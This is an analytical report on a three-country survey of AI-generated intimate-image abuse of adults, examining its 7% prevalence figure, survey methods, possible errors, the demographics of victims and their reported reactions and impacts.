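# AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adults Made Without Consent: The Study That Found One in 14 Affected, and the Other Evidence

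## The study and the background to it

AI-generated image-based abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share an AI-created or AI-altered intimate image of a real person without their consent. An intimate image is a nude or sexual photo or video. In a study that RMIT University in Melbourne publicised in November 2026, 7% of adults surveyed in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States reported that someone had done at least one of these things to them since they turned 18. Nicola Henry, an RMIT professor, led the research, and Rebecca Umbach of Google co-authored it.

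The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*. HealthDay (2026), a health news service, dates the paper to 8 September 2026 and the university's press release to 3 November. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) dates the release to Wednesday 4 November. The one-day difference is probably due to time zones, since Wednesday morning in Melbourne is still Tuesday in the United States.

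More than 7,200 people took part, so 7% is roughly 500 of them. The 7% is a share of people, not of images or incidents, so a woman who had twenty fakes made of her counts once, as does a man who received a single threat. HealthDay reports that a little over 4% of respondents said someone had made such an image of them, about 4% said someone had shared one, and just under 4% said someone had threatened to. Those rates add up to about 12%, more than the 7% total, because many people reported more than one of the three acts. The arithmetic implies that at least about a third of the victims did.

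RMIT and the news outlets that covered its release put the result as "one in 15". Both that and "one in 14" round to 7%, but one in 14 (7.1%) is closer than one in 15 (6.7%). RMIT may have started from an unrounded figure slightly below 7%, or it may have preferred the rounder number. The separate rates for men and women, 10.2% and 3.8%, average exactly 7.0%, which is weak evidence for the second explanation. In a sample of this size, the difference between one in 14 and one in 15 is only about 34 people.

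By coincidence, another study published in the same autumn also arrived at a figure of one in fourteen. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found that 138 women and nine men were depicted in sexual deepfakes or had some association with them, or one in fourteen of the women and one in five hundred of the men. Shultz counted material about politicians that an outsider could find online, whereas Henry's team asked members of the public what had happened to them.

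Google paid for Henry's study. The project's web page, RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, lists Deakin University, Queensland University of Technology and Google's Trust & Safety research team as collaborators. Umbach is a criminologist by training, and *AI-Generated Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, by Umbach, Henry and Shelby, credits her earlier work with helping to change how victims report images to Google. Google had already funded one project by Henry, on threats to share intimate images of any kind, which Zheng describes in *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*. People can come across these images through Google's search engine, so the company has an interest in how responsibility is divided among toolmakers, platforms and lawmakers, though it is less clear whether that interest would push the 7% figure up or down.

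The findings build on earlier work with the same dataset, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026). Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, gave the 7,231 respondents short invented scenarios and found that they strongly condemned the practice but had little familiarity with the technology. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, examined respondents' own behaviour, both committing the abuse and viewing the images. These papers cannot confirm one another because they all rely on answers from the same people, so anything unusual about the sample applies to all of them.

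### What the definition takes in and leaves out

A sexual deepfake is a fake but realistic intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI. Eaton et al. (2025) classify sexual deepfakes as image-based sexual abuse, alongside abuse with real pictures. RMIT University's project page defines image-based sexual abuse as taking, creating or sharing nude or sexual images without consent, including threats to share them. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) places image-based sexual abuse within the broader category of technology-facilitated sexual violence, which also includes online sexual harassment and exploitation.

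If a man uses AI to make a fake intimate image of a woman he works with, he has committed the first of the acts that the researchers counted, even if he keeps the file on his laptop. If he posts it to a group chat, he has also shared it. If he tells her he will send it to her family unless she pays him, that is sextortion, which means threatening to share someone's intimate images, often to get money, more images or compliance. Eaton et al. apply the word to any such threat, with or without a demand. The woman can report only what she knows about, and she may never find out about an image he keeps to himself.

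The definition excludes several related situations. For example, it does not cover a real nude photo that a woman sent her boyfriend and that he put online after they separated, because no one used AI on it. Posting the photo is still image-based sexual abuse, and may do her as much damage as a fake would.

If an office worker edits a colleague's holiday picture by hand, in a photo editor with no AI features, until it looks like a nude, the result is a fake made without consent, but it is not AI-generated. Respondents are likely to find this distinction the hardest to make, because the colleague sees a finished picture and may not know what software produced it.

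It is not abuse if two partners agree to make an AI image of one of them and keep it to themselves. Researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University, whose 2024 survey Newswise covered, warned that efforts to stop synthetic nudes also need to "protect consensual use cases". But consent to making an image doesn't cover everything done with it later, so if one partner forwards it to a friend without asking the other, that is sharing without consent.

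The image also has to show a real person. Döring and Le (2026) distinguish purely synthetic pornography, which resembles nobody in particular, from deepfakes of actual individuals. A generated nude of an invented woman may raise other concerns, but it depicts nobody who could have reported it in the survey. Finally, the researchers counted only what happened in adulthood. The 7% therefore excludes a 20-year-old whose schoolmates made a fake of her when she was 16, if nothing similar has happened to her since.

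### From celebrities to ordinary people

*The Deepfakes We Missed*, a 2026 position paper, traces the assumptions behind a decade of deepfake detection research to 2017–2019, when computer scientists worried about manipulated footage of public figures, mass misinformation and fraudulent video evidence. But in the paper's own accounting of incidents from 2022 to 2026, the dominant harms included intimate images that people made of their peers and scam calls in cloned voices.

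The main change in between was that the tools became easier to use. They now need only an ordinary photograph, which almost everybody has online, whereas abuse with real images requires an intimate picture that the perpetrator has to receive, steal or secretly take. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) already described deepfake technologies as "ubiquitous". An early sign of the shift was a school case in which the victims did not need to be well known. In October 2023, male students in New Jersey made fake explicit images of more than 30 female classmates, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026).

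Public attention shifted more slowly. In mid-2024 Newswise reported that much of the discussion still centred on celebrities, although the images were also harming people who were not famous. Henry presented the 2026 result as evidence of this wider harm, telling reporters that the abuse reaches people across the community, "not just celebrities and public figures". Unlike a search for famous names, a survey of the general public can support that claim. The 2026 result does not show how fast the problem is growing, as Henry acknowledged in comments quoted in UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images*.

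The name of the problem has changed too. Newspapers and some laws long used "revenge porn" for the sharing of intimate pictures without consent. Researchers and victims' groups objected to both words. "Revenge" implies a bitter former partner, and often there isn't one. SBS's *Image abuse and what to do about it*, an Australian broadcaster's account of earlier research, puts partners and former partners behind only 39% of cases with female victims and 30% of those with male victims. Others do it to control someone, to extort money or to amuse their friends. "Revenge" also suggests that the victim did something to provoke it. Chayn's *Image-based abuse*, a guide for survivors, rejects "porn" because it describes a violation of privacy and trust as if it were entertainment. *Understanding and Combatting Youth Experiences of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse* also criticizes the popular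 phrase for missing the many contexts in which such abuse takes place.

Henry's group proposed "image-based abuse" instead, and RMIT University's *Research tackles image-based abuse and instigates legislative reform* credits the group with introducing the term. It covers taking, creating and distributing images, as well as threats, so it could include AI fakes without being redefined. Researchers still use different terms. Henry and Umbach use "AI-generated image-based sexual abuse" (AI-IBSA), but their 2024 paper used "non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery", and other researchers write "AI-generated non-consensual intimate images" or "deepfake pornography". These terms largely overlap, but a study of "deepfake pornography" may, for example, leave out threats and so report a lower number than a study that includes them.

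### Terms for reading a survey

The 7% is a prevalence, meaning the share of a population that has had an experience within a stated period. The period here is "since age 18", which covers two years for a respondent of 20 and more than four decades for one of 60, though the technology has existed only for the last several of those years. Anyone who has been a victim since turning 18 stays in the count for good, so the 7% is not the share of adults affected in a given year and is not directly comparable with a figure for the past twelve months.

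Researchers estimate prevalence by questioning a sample of the population, and how safely they can generalise from it depends on how they find its members. In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection. For example, a statistics office might draw addresses at random from a national register and send an interviewer to each one. Some people will refuse, but because the office chose whom to approach at random, it can calculate how far the result is likely to be off by chance alone.

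People join an online panel by signing up with a research company to answer surveys, usually for a reward, and the company invites some of them to each new study. The University of Washington and Georgetown researchers found their 315 respondents through a website of this kind. Henry's three-country survey also ran online, according to RMIT University's project page. Panels are fast and fairly cheap, and some people may find it easier to disclose sexual abuse online than to an interviewer at the door. But panel members choose to join, and they may spend more time online than other people, which could plausibly affect their chance of becoming a target.

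Researchers try to correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population. For example, a survey might reach 600 women and 400 men in a country with equal numbers of each. If 4% of the women and 10% of the men report abuse, that is 24 women and 40 men, or 6.4% of the sample. The researchers would then count each woman's answer 0.83 times and each man's 1.25 times. The 24 women now count as 20 and the 40 men as 50, so the estimate rises to 7.0%.

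Real surveys usually weight on several characteristics. In the earlier study of sextortion, whose abstract is on Google Research's *Rebecca Umbach* page, the researchers weighted by gender, age, region and population. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured and whose distribution in the population they know. If the young men on a panel use the internet differently from other young men, counting each of them as 1.25 people leaves that difference in the results.

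Individual answers can also be wrong. A false positive is a respondent who answers yes although the experience never happened to them, perhaps because they misread the question or clicked through without reading it. A false negative is a victim who answers no, out of shame or because they never learned that the image exists.

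## How the survey was done and how far its 7 percent can be trusted

News reports in November 2026 gave the sample size but little else about the method. More detail is public about the companion paper, which used the same sample to study who makes and views the images. The study of victims may differ slightly from that paper in its questions and in how the researchers combined data from the three countries.

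### The panel and the three countries

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the team recruited respondents through Sago, a large market research company with its own online panels. About 2,400 people took part in each country; 50–51% were women, 12–13% identified as LGBTQ+ and 18–20% had a disability.

The researchers chose Australia, the UK and the US because of evidence that all three have high "deepfake porn" traffic, so the 7% is probably a poor guide to countries with less of it.

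RMIT University dates the project to 2024, and Hedrih was describing results in May 2026, so Sago probably collected the answers in 2024 or 2025. The 7% was therefore probably a year or two old when news outlets reported it. The same survey would probably find a higher percentage today, because the tools have spread since then and the figure includes anyone ever affected.

Panel companies usually set quotas and stop inviting a group, such as women over 55, once enough of its members have answered. Hedrih does not mention quotas, but the nearly even split between women and men suggests that Sago used them. Hedrih also does not describe any checks for careless respondents.

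An imbalance in one minority group doesn't change the total much. Suppose that LGBTQ+ people make up 12.5% of the sample but only 6% of the population, and that they are about twice as likely as others to be victims. That ratio is borrowed from the team's ten-country survey of sextortion, whose abstract on Google Research's page gives it as 2.07. Correcting the imbalance would lower the estimate from 7.0% to about 6.6%.

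A trait that nearly everyone on the panel shares could affect the result far more. For example, if extra time online doubles panel members' risk, the true rate in the population could be much closer to half the measured rate. The survey could also undercount victims. HealthDay reports that 51% of victims deleted a social media account or changed their privacy settings, and people who withdraw from the internet after such an experience may stop answering online surveys.

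### What the researchers asked

Hedrih quotes one survey question about respondents' own behaviour: how many times since turning 18 they had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. The wording describes an act and avoids labels such as "deepfake" or "abuse", which people understand in different ways. It also covers images altered without AI, such as with a photo editor.

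The researchers therefore had to separate AI images from the rest, and Hedrih's figures show that they did. In the companion paper, 3.2% of respondents reported making, sharing or threatening to share AI images. Another 1.4% reported doing so with altered images that did not involve AI, 0.5% were unsure whether AI was used, and 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. If the first three groups do not overlap, a survey that asked about fake images without singling out AI would have produced a rate of 5.1%, more than 50% higher than 3.2%.

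If the team sorted the victims' answers the same way, the 7% also leaves out hand-edited fakes and cases where the victim was unsure. Xinhua's summary fits this, since it describes the images as created or altered using AI.

Few questionnaires in this field have been formally tested to see whether they measure what they are supposed to. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse*, a review of 218 studies, found 30 that measured image-based sexual abuse, and only six of those 30 measures had been tested in this way. Comparing percentages from different surveys is therefore less reliable than it looks, because two teams may be counting somewhat different experiences.

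### Whether victims can tell that AI was used

Victims often have to guess what software produced a fake, and Henry and colleagues found that these respondents knew little about the technology. HealthDay reports that one American man told the researchers someone had made "fake pics" of him and tried to blackmail him. He had no obvious way of knowing whether the blackmailer had used AI or an ordinary photo editor.

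Wrong guesses about whether AI made an image can make the figure too low or too high. Suppose that, of 1,000 adults, 60 have appeared in an AI fake and another 30 in a hand-edited one. If a fifth of each group guess wrong, the researchers will count 48 people from the first group and six from the second, or 54 instead of 60. But AI is constantly in the news, so many victims of a convincing fake will assume AI made it. If all 60 answer correctly and half of the other 30 wrongly blame AI, the count rises to 75.

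The long time window adds to the problem. A woman of 50 may remember a fake picture from 2009, before today's tools existed, and describe it as AI because that is how people make fakes now.

Threats are even harder to classify because the target may have no image to inspect. The 0.3% who had threatened to share nonexistent images show that some threats are bluffs. Some respondents who reported a threat may have faced a bluff, which could still have frightened them but is not evidence that anyone made an AI image.

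### Weighting and the margin of error

Equal samples from three countries of very different sizes leave the researchers with a choice. They can average the countries equally, or they can weight each one by its population. In the companion paper, Hedrih gives the rates as 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Their simple average is 4.1%, well above the published 3.2%. Weighting by approximate adult population closes the gap:

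| Country | Adults (millions, approximate) | Share of the total | Rate in the companion paper | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 267 | 78% | 2.6% | 2.03 points |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 16% | 6.1% | 0.96 points |
| Australia | 21 | 6% | 3.5% | 0.21 points |
| All three | 342 | 100% | | 3.2% |

The match is strong evidence that the team weighted responses by country population, as it had in its ten-country survey of sextortion. If so, an American respondent's answer counted about 13 times as much as an Australian's.

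If the researchers pooled the 7% in the same way, it mostly reflects the American rate. Xinhua gives the Australian rate as 7.7%, which would contribute only about half a percentage point to the total. To produce 7% overall, the American rate would have to be about 7.3% if the British rate were as low as 5%, or about 6.3% if it were as high as 10%.

Weighting also affects the margin of error, which indicates how far a result might be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of 7,231 people, the 95% margin on a result of 7% is 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 7,231), or about 0.6 percentage points. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise because some people's answers count much more than others. With the weights in the table, the sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of 3,800 people, so the margin grows to roughly 0.8 points, giving a range of 6.2%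 to 7.8%.

Australia had about 2,400 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so its rate of 7.7% is not clearly different from the overall 7%. The gap between men (10.2%) and women (3.8%) is far too large to be due to chance.

These margins assume a random sample, so for a panel like Sago's they are only a minimum. They also leave out the errors that probably matter more.

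### People who say yes by mistake

The effect of wrong answers follows from a short formula:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Sensitivity is the share of real victims who answer yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-victims who do. If sensitivity is 100% and the false-positive rate is 3%, an observed 7% corresponds to a true rate of about 4.1%.

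A small error rate inflates the estimate this much because victims are rare. If the true rate is 4.1%, a sample of 1,000 adults has 41 victims and 959 others. If 3% of those others are wrongly counted as victims, that adds 29 false cases, and the survey records 70 victims. If half of the 1,000 were victims, the same 3% error rate would add only 15 false cases to 500 real ones.

The table applies the formula to the published rates. The last column also assumes that a fifth of victims do not know what happened to them.

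| False-positive rate | True rate, all adults | Women | Men | All adults, if a fifth of victims do not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 8.75% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| 2% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| 3% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 5.2% |

If the false-positive rate were 3%, the women's rate would fall to nearly zero, and men would be about nine times as likely as women to be victims. False positives may also be more common among men. If so, the real gap between the sexes is smaller than the published one.

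Error rates of this size occur on online panels. In a 2022 experiment, the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, asked members of such a panel whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of adults under 30 said yes, although the true share rounds to zero. False answers could similarly have inflated the figures in Henry's study, where adults under 35 reported more AI-generated abuse than older people did.

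Still, 12% cannot be the error rate across Henry's whole sample, since only 7% said yes at all. The published rates set a tighter limit on one kind of carelessness, clicking yes to everything. The rates for the three acts add up to about 12%, and 7% of respondents reported at least one act, so no more than about 2.5% can have reported all three. Even if all of those people were clicking yes to everything, about 4.5% of respondents would remain who reported one or two of the acts. This limit does not apply to people who clicked at random, because they could have said yes to only one act.

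The victims' reactions offer a check on random clicking. With a 3% false-positive rate, about 110 of the roughly 140 women recorded as victims would be false cases. If they had also clicked at random through the follow-up questions, many should have chosen the unlikely answers. According to HealthDay, only 1% of these women said they were "OK with it" and 4% found it funny, whereas 42% feared for their safety. Random answers would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so 3% looks too high for women. Among men, 11% were "OK with it" and 12% found it funny. Men may care less, or more of them may have clicked carelessly, and these figures don't show which.

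People who misread the question would pass this test, because their distress is real. A woman whose former boyfriend posted a genuine photo of her might report it under a question about AI images. Many people could make this mistake. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on forensic investigations, cites a survey in which 22.6% of respondents had experienced image-based sexual abuse. If 15% of adults have experienced only abuse without AI, and one in ten of them reports it as AI abuse, that alone adds 1.5 percentage points to the estimate.

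Written accounts from some victims lend support to the 7% figure, since someone who describes who made a fake and how they learned of it is unlikely to have ticked a box by accident. But HealthDay quotes only a handful of these accounts, and they are not evidence that all of the roughly 500 people recorded as victims answered correctly. Survey companies can also remove people who finish implausibly fast or fail a question planted to test attention. These checks lower the false-positive rate, but some careless respondents get through, and even a 1% false-positive rate can noticeably inflate the estimate for a rare experience.

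Another defence is that other surveys show similar patterns. *Sextortion*, a review of earlier research, describes a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK in which men, young people and ethnic minorities were more likely to be victims of sextortion. Umbach and colleagues found that men reported deepfake abuse more often in their ten-country survey. These similarities make it less likely that the pattern comes from a fault found only in Sago's panel. They are weaker evidence against careless answering, since young men may answer carelessly on every panel.

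A British survey of 1,700 people, which the consultancy Crest Advisory carried out for the police, produced the same figure. It found that 7% had appeared in a sexual or erotic deepfake, according to LiFO's *Ένας στους τέσσερις δεν ανησυχεί για σεξουαλικό deepfake υλικό που έχει δημιουργηθεί*, a Greek news report. The match is partly a coincidence, because Crest's figure covers people depicted in a deepfake, and only a little over 4% of Henry's respondents said that someone had made an image of them.

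In Crest's survey, 51% of the people who said they had appeared in a deepfake also said they had reported it to the police. Scaled to about 54 million British adults, Crest's results would mean that nearly two million people had made such reports, but police in England and Wales record only roughly 200,000 sexual offences of all kinds in a year. Many of Crest's respondents must have been mistaken about the deepfake, the report or both, so the survey gives Henry's 7% little independent support.

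### Victims who do not know

The 7 percent could also be too low. Henry said in remarks quoted by HealthDay that "the true scale may be even greater", because some people never learn that an image exists. *Traces of Abuse* also says that image-based sexual abuse often happens without the victim's knowledge. One young American woman in Henry's study found out about a fake video only because a friend forwarded it to her.

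If a fifth of victims do not know about the images and nobody says yes by mistake, the true rate is 7% ÷ 0.8, or 8.75%. If half do not know, it is 14%. A survey that relies on victims' own reports cannot show which figure is closer, because victims who do not know about the images cannot report them.

People usually know about threats, because a blackmailer has to contact them, but they have no way to notice an image that its maker keeps private. Respondents reported the making of images only slightly more often than threats, but the real gap could be much wider.

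Of the respondents, 7% reported at least one act and a little over 4% reported that someone had made an image, so nearly 3% reported sharing or a threat without reporting that anyone had made the image. Some of these people may have agreed to the making of an image but not to its distribution, and others may have received a threat when no image existed. Some probably answered no to the question about making because they did not know who had made the image. The 4% for making is therefore likely to be too low, even among people who knew that something had happened.

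Cases that victims don't know about could also distort the comparison between the sexes. If people more often use fakes of men for blackmail and fakes of women for private viewing, men will learn of the abuse more often than women. But only an extreme difference in awareness would erase the gap. Even if every male victim knew, nearly two thirds of female victims would have to be unaware for women's true rate to match the men's 10.2%.

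The two kinds of error partly cancel out. If the true rate is 7% and a fifth of victims do not know they are victims, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would bring the observed rate back to 7%. With modest errors in both directions, the true rate could be between about 5% and 9%, though nobody has measured either error in this survey.

### Google's part in the research

Google paid for the survey, and its employees helped write both the study of victims and the companion paper. Umbach, a staff researcher in the company's trust and safety division, is also the companion paper's lead author, and Renee Shelby of Google Research is a co-author.

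A company in this position could influence which questions researchers ask and which results they emphasise, but it would find it harder to influence the answers of 7,231 panel members. The weaknesses described above would exist whoever had funded the survey. The public conclusions don't especially favour Google either, since Henry called for "greater responsibility on technology companies" and for safety measures in AI tools from the outset. Umbach's comments in HealthDay put more weight on cooperation between universities and technology companies.

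A team without industry money could best guard against both the funder's influence and the panel's faults by repeating the questions on a probability sample. It could also add an absurd question, like Pew's about submarines, to estimate how many people say yes to anything.

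## What the victims reported

About 500 of the 7,231 people in the three-country survey said they had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse as adults. The researchers asked them what happened, who was responsible, how they felt, how it affected their lives and what they did about it. Percentages for victims are therefore based on roughly 500 answers at most, and percentages for female victims on perhaps 140.

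### Making, sharing and threatening

An Indonesian news report, Jawa Pos' *1 dari 15 Orang Dewasa Pernah Jadi Korban Pelecehan Berbasis AI*, gives the most exact rates: 4.4% for sharing, 4.3% for making or altering an image, and 3.6% for threats. These are percentages of everyone surveyed, although Jawa Pos describes them as percentages of the victims. Every victim reported at least one of the three acts, so percentages of victims would add up to at least 100. The figures also fit the rounded rates in HealthDay.

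The three rates add up to 12.3% because many victims reported more than one act. On average, each victim reported about 1.8. The share who reported more than one is between 38%, if all of them reported all three acts, and 76%, if they all reported exactly two.

About 63% of the victims said someone had shared an image, 61% said someone had made one, and 51% said they had been threatened. These shares come from dividing the rate for each experience by the overall rate of 7%. More than a third of the victims therefore did not report any sharing. Some of them may have known of an image that was never shared, and others may only have been threatened. The news reports' figures for feelings and impacts do not separate people whose images were shared from people who were only threatened.

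### Country, age and other differences

Australia's rate of 7.7% represents about 185 people. The Queenslander wrote that Australia "fared worst" of the three countries. Xinhua, reporting on the university's statement, said only that the Australian rate was slightly higher than the combined rate, so The Queenslander may have inferred the ranking.

If the ranking is correct, it limits the other two rates. With the population weighting that the researchers probably used, the American rate would have to be between about 6.8% and 7.7%, because a lower rate would require a British rate above Australia's to reach the combined 7.0%. The British rate could be between about 3.3% and 7.7%. A rate near the bottom of that range would be surprising, since British respondents were the most likely to admit committing this kind of abuse. However, victims and perpetrators may live in different countries.

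Adults under 35, people from racial and ethnic minorities and people with disabilities also reported higher rates, according to HealthDay. Instead of racial and ethnic minorities, The Queenslander refers to people from "culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds", an Australian term that usually covers migrants and people who speak a language other than English at home. The two outlets are probably describing the same result, but the labels cover different people. A white German who moved to Sydney, for example, would fit the Australian term but not HealthDay's.

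None of the news coverage gives percentages for these groups or says whether the researchers adjusted the comparisons for other characteristics. Adjustment matters because the groups overlap. Suppose that 12% of people under 35 and 4% of older people are victims, whatever their ethnicity. If half of the minority respondents are under 35 but only a quarter of the others are, the minority rate will be 8% and the rate for everyone else 6%. That gap would come entirely from age, and it would disappear in an adjusted result that compared people of the same age.

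By contrast, age differences probably narrow the gap between people with and without disabilities. Disability is generally more common among older people, who reported less of this abuse, so the gap could be larger among people of the same age.

The difference in risk between age groups may be larger than the reported rates suggest, because the youngest respondents had the fewest adult years in which to become victims. If 20-year-olds and 34-year-olds had reported the same rate, the 20-year-olds would have faced a much higher risk per year.

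HealthDay, The Queenslander and UNN do not include sexuality in their lists of higher-risk groups, but earlier research suggests that risk may differ by sexuality. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), which used the team's 2023 survey of ten countries, found that LGBTQ+ men and women were more likely than others to have experienced image-based sexual abuse of any kind. It also cites a study by Flynn and colleagues in which sexual minorities reported more digitally altered images.

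The three-country survey was large enough to detect a big difference in risk between LGBTQ+ people and others. It included about 900 LGBTQ+ people, of whom about 65 would have reported being victims if their risk were the same as everyone's, and about 110 if they were twice as likely as others to be victims. The news reports don't mention a difference, perhaps because it was small or shrank after adjustment for age. But the university may also have left it out of its press release, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that there was no difference.

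### Men and women

The abuse was reported by 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women, so men were about 2.7 times as likely to report it. Men therefore make up roughly 73% of the victims, or about 365 people, and women about 140. These counts are approximate because the published percentages are probably weighted.

HealthDay applied the gender figures to the wrong question. It reported that more than 10% of men and fewer than 4% of women had had images created using their likeness, but only 4.3% of the whole sample reported this. Men are about half of the sample, so if 10.2% of them had reported it, the overall rate would have been about 5.1% even if no woman had. Xinhua correctly applies the figures to the three acts combined.

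The gap between men and women is specific to AI-generated abuse, or at least much larger there. When Umbach and colleagues asked about all image-based sexual abuse, they found identical overall rates for men and women. Some of the gap may come from blackmail by strangers, and some from men who answered yes by mistake.

Men are nearly three quarters of the victims, so any figure for "victims" mostly describes men. This includes the results on perpetrators, impacts and responses, which the news reports do not break down by sex.

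### Who was responsible

According to HealthDay, 56% of victims said they knew the perpetrator only online, 30% had met or interacted with the person face to face, and 14% knew nothing about who it was. One young American woman wrote that a boy on her college course had made a deepfake of her and passed it around. A middle-aged British man described a fake that also depicted his best friend's wife, which suggests that whoever made it knew something about his life. She was also a victim, but the survey would have missed her unless she took part.

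HealthDay describes these as answers about the person who created the deepfake. But only about 61% of victims, or about 310 people, reported that someone had made an image. Either only those people answered the question, or it covered anyone who made, shared or threatened to share an image. After allowing for the probable weighting, the margin of error on the 56% is about 6 percentage points with 500 answers and nearly 8 with 310. In both cases, people known only online clearly outnumber people met in person.

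This pattern differs from the one in research on image-based sexual abuse generally. In the ten-country survey, most victims said the perpetrator was a current or former partner. In the three-country survey, people the victim had met in person account for only 30%, and that group also includes classmates, colleagues and friends. Partners must therefore commit a much smaller share of AI-generated abuse, unless many of the people known only online were online partners. A smaller share is plausible, since making a fake does not require access to a real intimate picture. Umbach and colleagues also cite a study of Reddit posts in which strangers were more likely than partners to use intimate images to demand money.

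"Known only online" could include a match on a dating app, a friend of ten years from an online game, or a scammer who first wrote an hour before making the threat. It could also include people the victim knows in person, such as a colleague using a false profile, so the 30% may be too low.

The answers may also differ between men and women. The combined figure would still be 30% if half of the female victims but only about 22% of the male victims had met the perpetrator in person. A woman could then reasonably worry more about people around her than the combined figure implies.

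### How victims felt

Women reported worse reactions than men on every measure HealthDay covered. The margins in the last column are estimates based on about 140 women and 365 men, with an allowance for unequal weights.

| Reaction | Women | Men | Difference | Approximate margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any negative reaction | 88% | 71% | 17 points | ±10 |
| Depressed | 43% | 26% | 17 points | ±13 |
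| Afraid for their safety | 42% | 18% | 24 points | ±13 |
| Sad | 33% | 11% | 22 points | ±12 |
| "OK with it" | 1% | 11% | 10 points | ±5 |
| Found it funny | 4% | 12% | 8 points | ±6 |

All six differences are larger than their margins of error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any of them. Their sizes are much less certain. The gap in depression, for example, could be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. The 1% of women who were "OK with it" is only one or two people.

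UNN reports that women's worse reactions may reflect gender inequality, stigma and risks to safety that fall more heavily on women. The survey cannot test these explanations, but they fit its results, since fear for safety shows the largest of the six gaps between women and men. The type of abuse may also matter. If men more often received threats from strangers and women more often found that people they knew had seen an image, their reactions would differ even if both responded the same way to the same event. The American man said he "just laughed" at the attempt to blackmail him over "fake pics".

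Several victims talked about other people believing that fakes were real. The young American woman whose friend forwarded her a fake video said the friend had assumed it was her until they spoke. Another young American woman said that many people online do not realise how convincing AI images have become. A victim may therefore have to persuade everyone who has seen an image that it is fake, including people who never ask her about it.

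Female victims reported worse reactions than male victims, but many more men reported the abuse, so a larger share of all men surveyed than of all women reported harm. About 1.6% of all women and 1.8% of all men were victims who feared for their safety. For depression the figures are 1.6% and 2.7%, and for any negative reaction 3.3% and 7.2%. If these answers are accurate, a support service that planned only for women would miss more than half of the people in distress. The figures for men are too high, however, if men were more likely to answer yes by mistake.

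Studies that compare victims with non-victims can also shed light on the gender difference, and they do not rely on people judging what caused their own feelings. Umbach and colleagues summarise two such studies, both on image-based abuse generally. Ruvalcaba and Eaton found lower psychological wellbeing among female victims than among other women, but found no such difference among men. Gassó and colleagues found more depression and anxiety among women whose images had been distributed, but not among men. However, male victims in that study were more than five times as likely as other men to show signs of psychological disorder overall. Men who tick "OK with it" may therefore be doing worse than their answers suggest, though it is also possible that men who were already unwell were more likely to become victims.

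News reports disagree on how many victims reacted negatively. HealthDay gives 88% of women and 71% of men, or about 76% of all victims combined. Jawa Pos gives more than 90% of all victims, which is higher than HealthDay's rate for either sex. Perhaps the higher figure includes anyone who chose at least one negative feeling, while the lower ones include only people whose feelings were mainly negative. A mistake is at least as likely, because Jawa Pos took its account from another news site and also misdescribed the rates for the three acts.

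Either total is higher than in an earlier survey led by Henry, which covered all image-based abuse. Among its 957 victims, 61.1% had negative feelings about their most significant experience and 38.9% had neutral or positive ones.

### The 87% who reported an impact

Almost 87% of victims, or about 440 people, reported at least one impact on their lives. The researchers asked about health and wellbeing, relationships, work and finances. News reports give only the total, so it is unclear how many people were affected in each area, or how seriously.

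Naming at least one impact gives little information about how severe it was or how long it lasted. Some of the coverage overstates the result. The Queenslander calls the impacts "quantifiable", and HealthDay calls them "lasting", a word that Xinhua and UNN do not use.

The 87% who reported an impact is also higher than the roughly 76% who had a negative reaction according to HealthDay's figures. On those figures, at least 11% of victims, or about 55 people, must have reported an impact without a negative reaction. Some may have been untroubled by the image but fallen out with a friend over it. Others may have counted the time they spent dealing with it as an impact, or ticked boxes carelessly. If the 90% in Jawa Pos is correct, there is no discrepancy.

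In the ten-country survey, 61.4% of the victims of any kind of image-based sexual abuse reported a harm. That survey included roughly 3,800 victims, so the gap of about 26 points between the two surveys is too large to be due to chance. But the surveys may differ in ways unrelated to AI, so the gap does not establish that AI fakes do more damage than real images.

The share of victims who report at least one harm depends heavily on which harms a survey lists and how many. If each harm affects 20% of victims, independently of the others, the share who tick at least one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of harms listed. With four harms, 59% of victims tick at least one. With nine, 87% do, although nobody has suffered any more. In practice, people who suffer one harm often suffer others too, so the share would rise more slowly. Adding mild harms, such as becoming more careful online, would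 raise it faster than adding severe ones, such as losing a job.

Unanswered questions can have a similar effect. In the ten-country survey, 15.9% of victims declined to say whether they had told anyone. If the same share skipped the question about harm but the researchers still counted them in the total, the rate among those who answered would be 73%, which alone would remove nearly half of the gap.

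The victims' experiences also differed. The ten-country survey included people who had been secretly photographed, some perhaps many years earlier, and its victims were split about evenly between men and women. About half of the victims of AI-generated abuse had faced a threat, which is hard to ignore, and most of their experiences were probably recent. Men reported fewer impacts in both surveys, so the large share of men among the victims of AI-generated abuse should have lowered the 87% figure.

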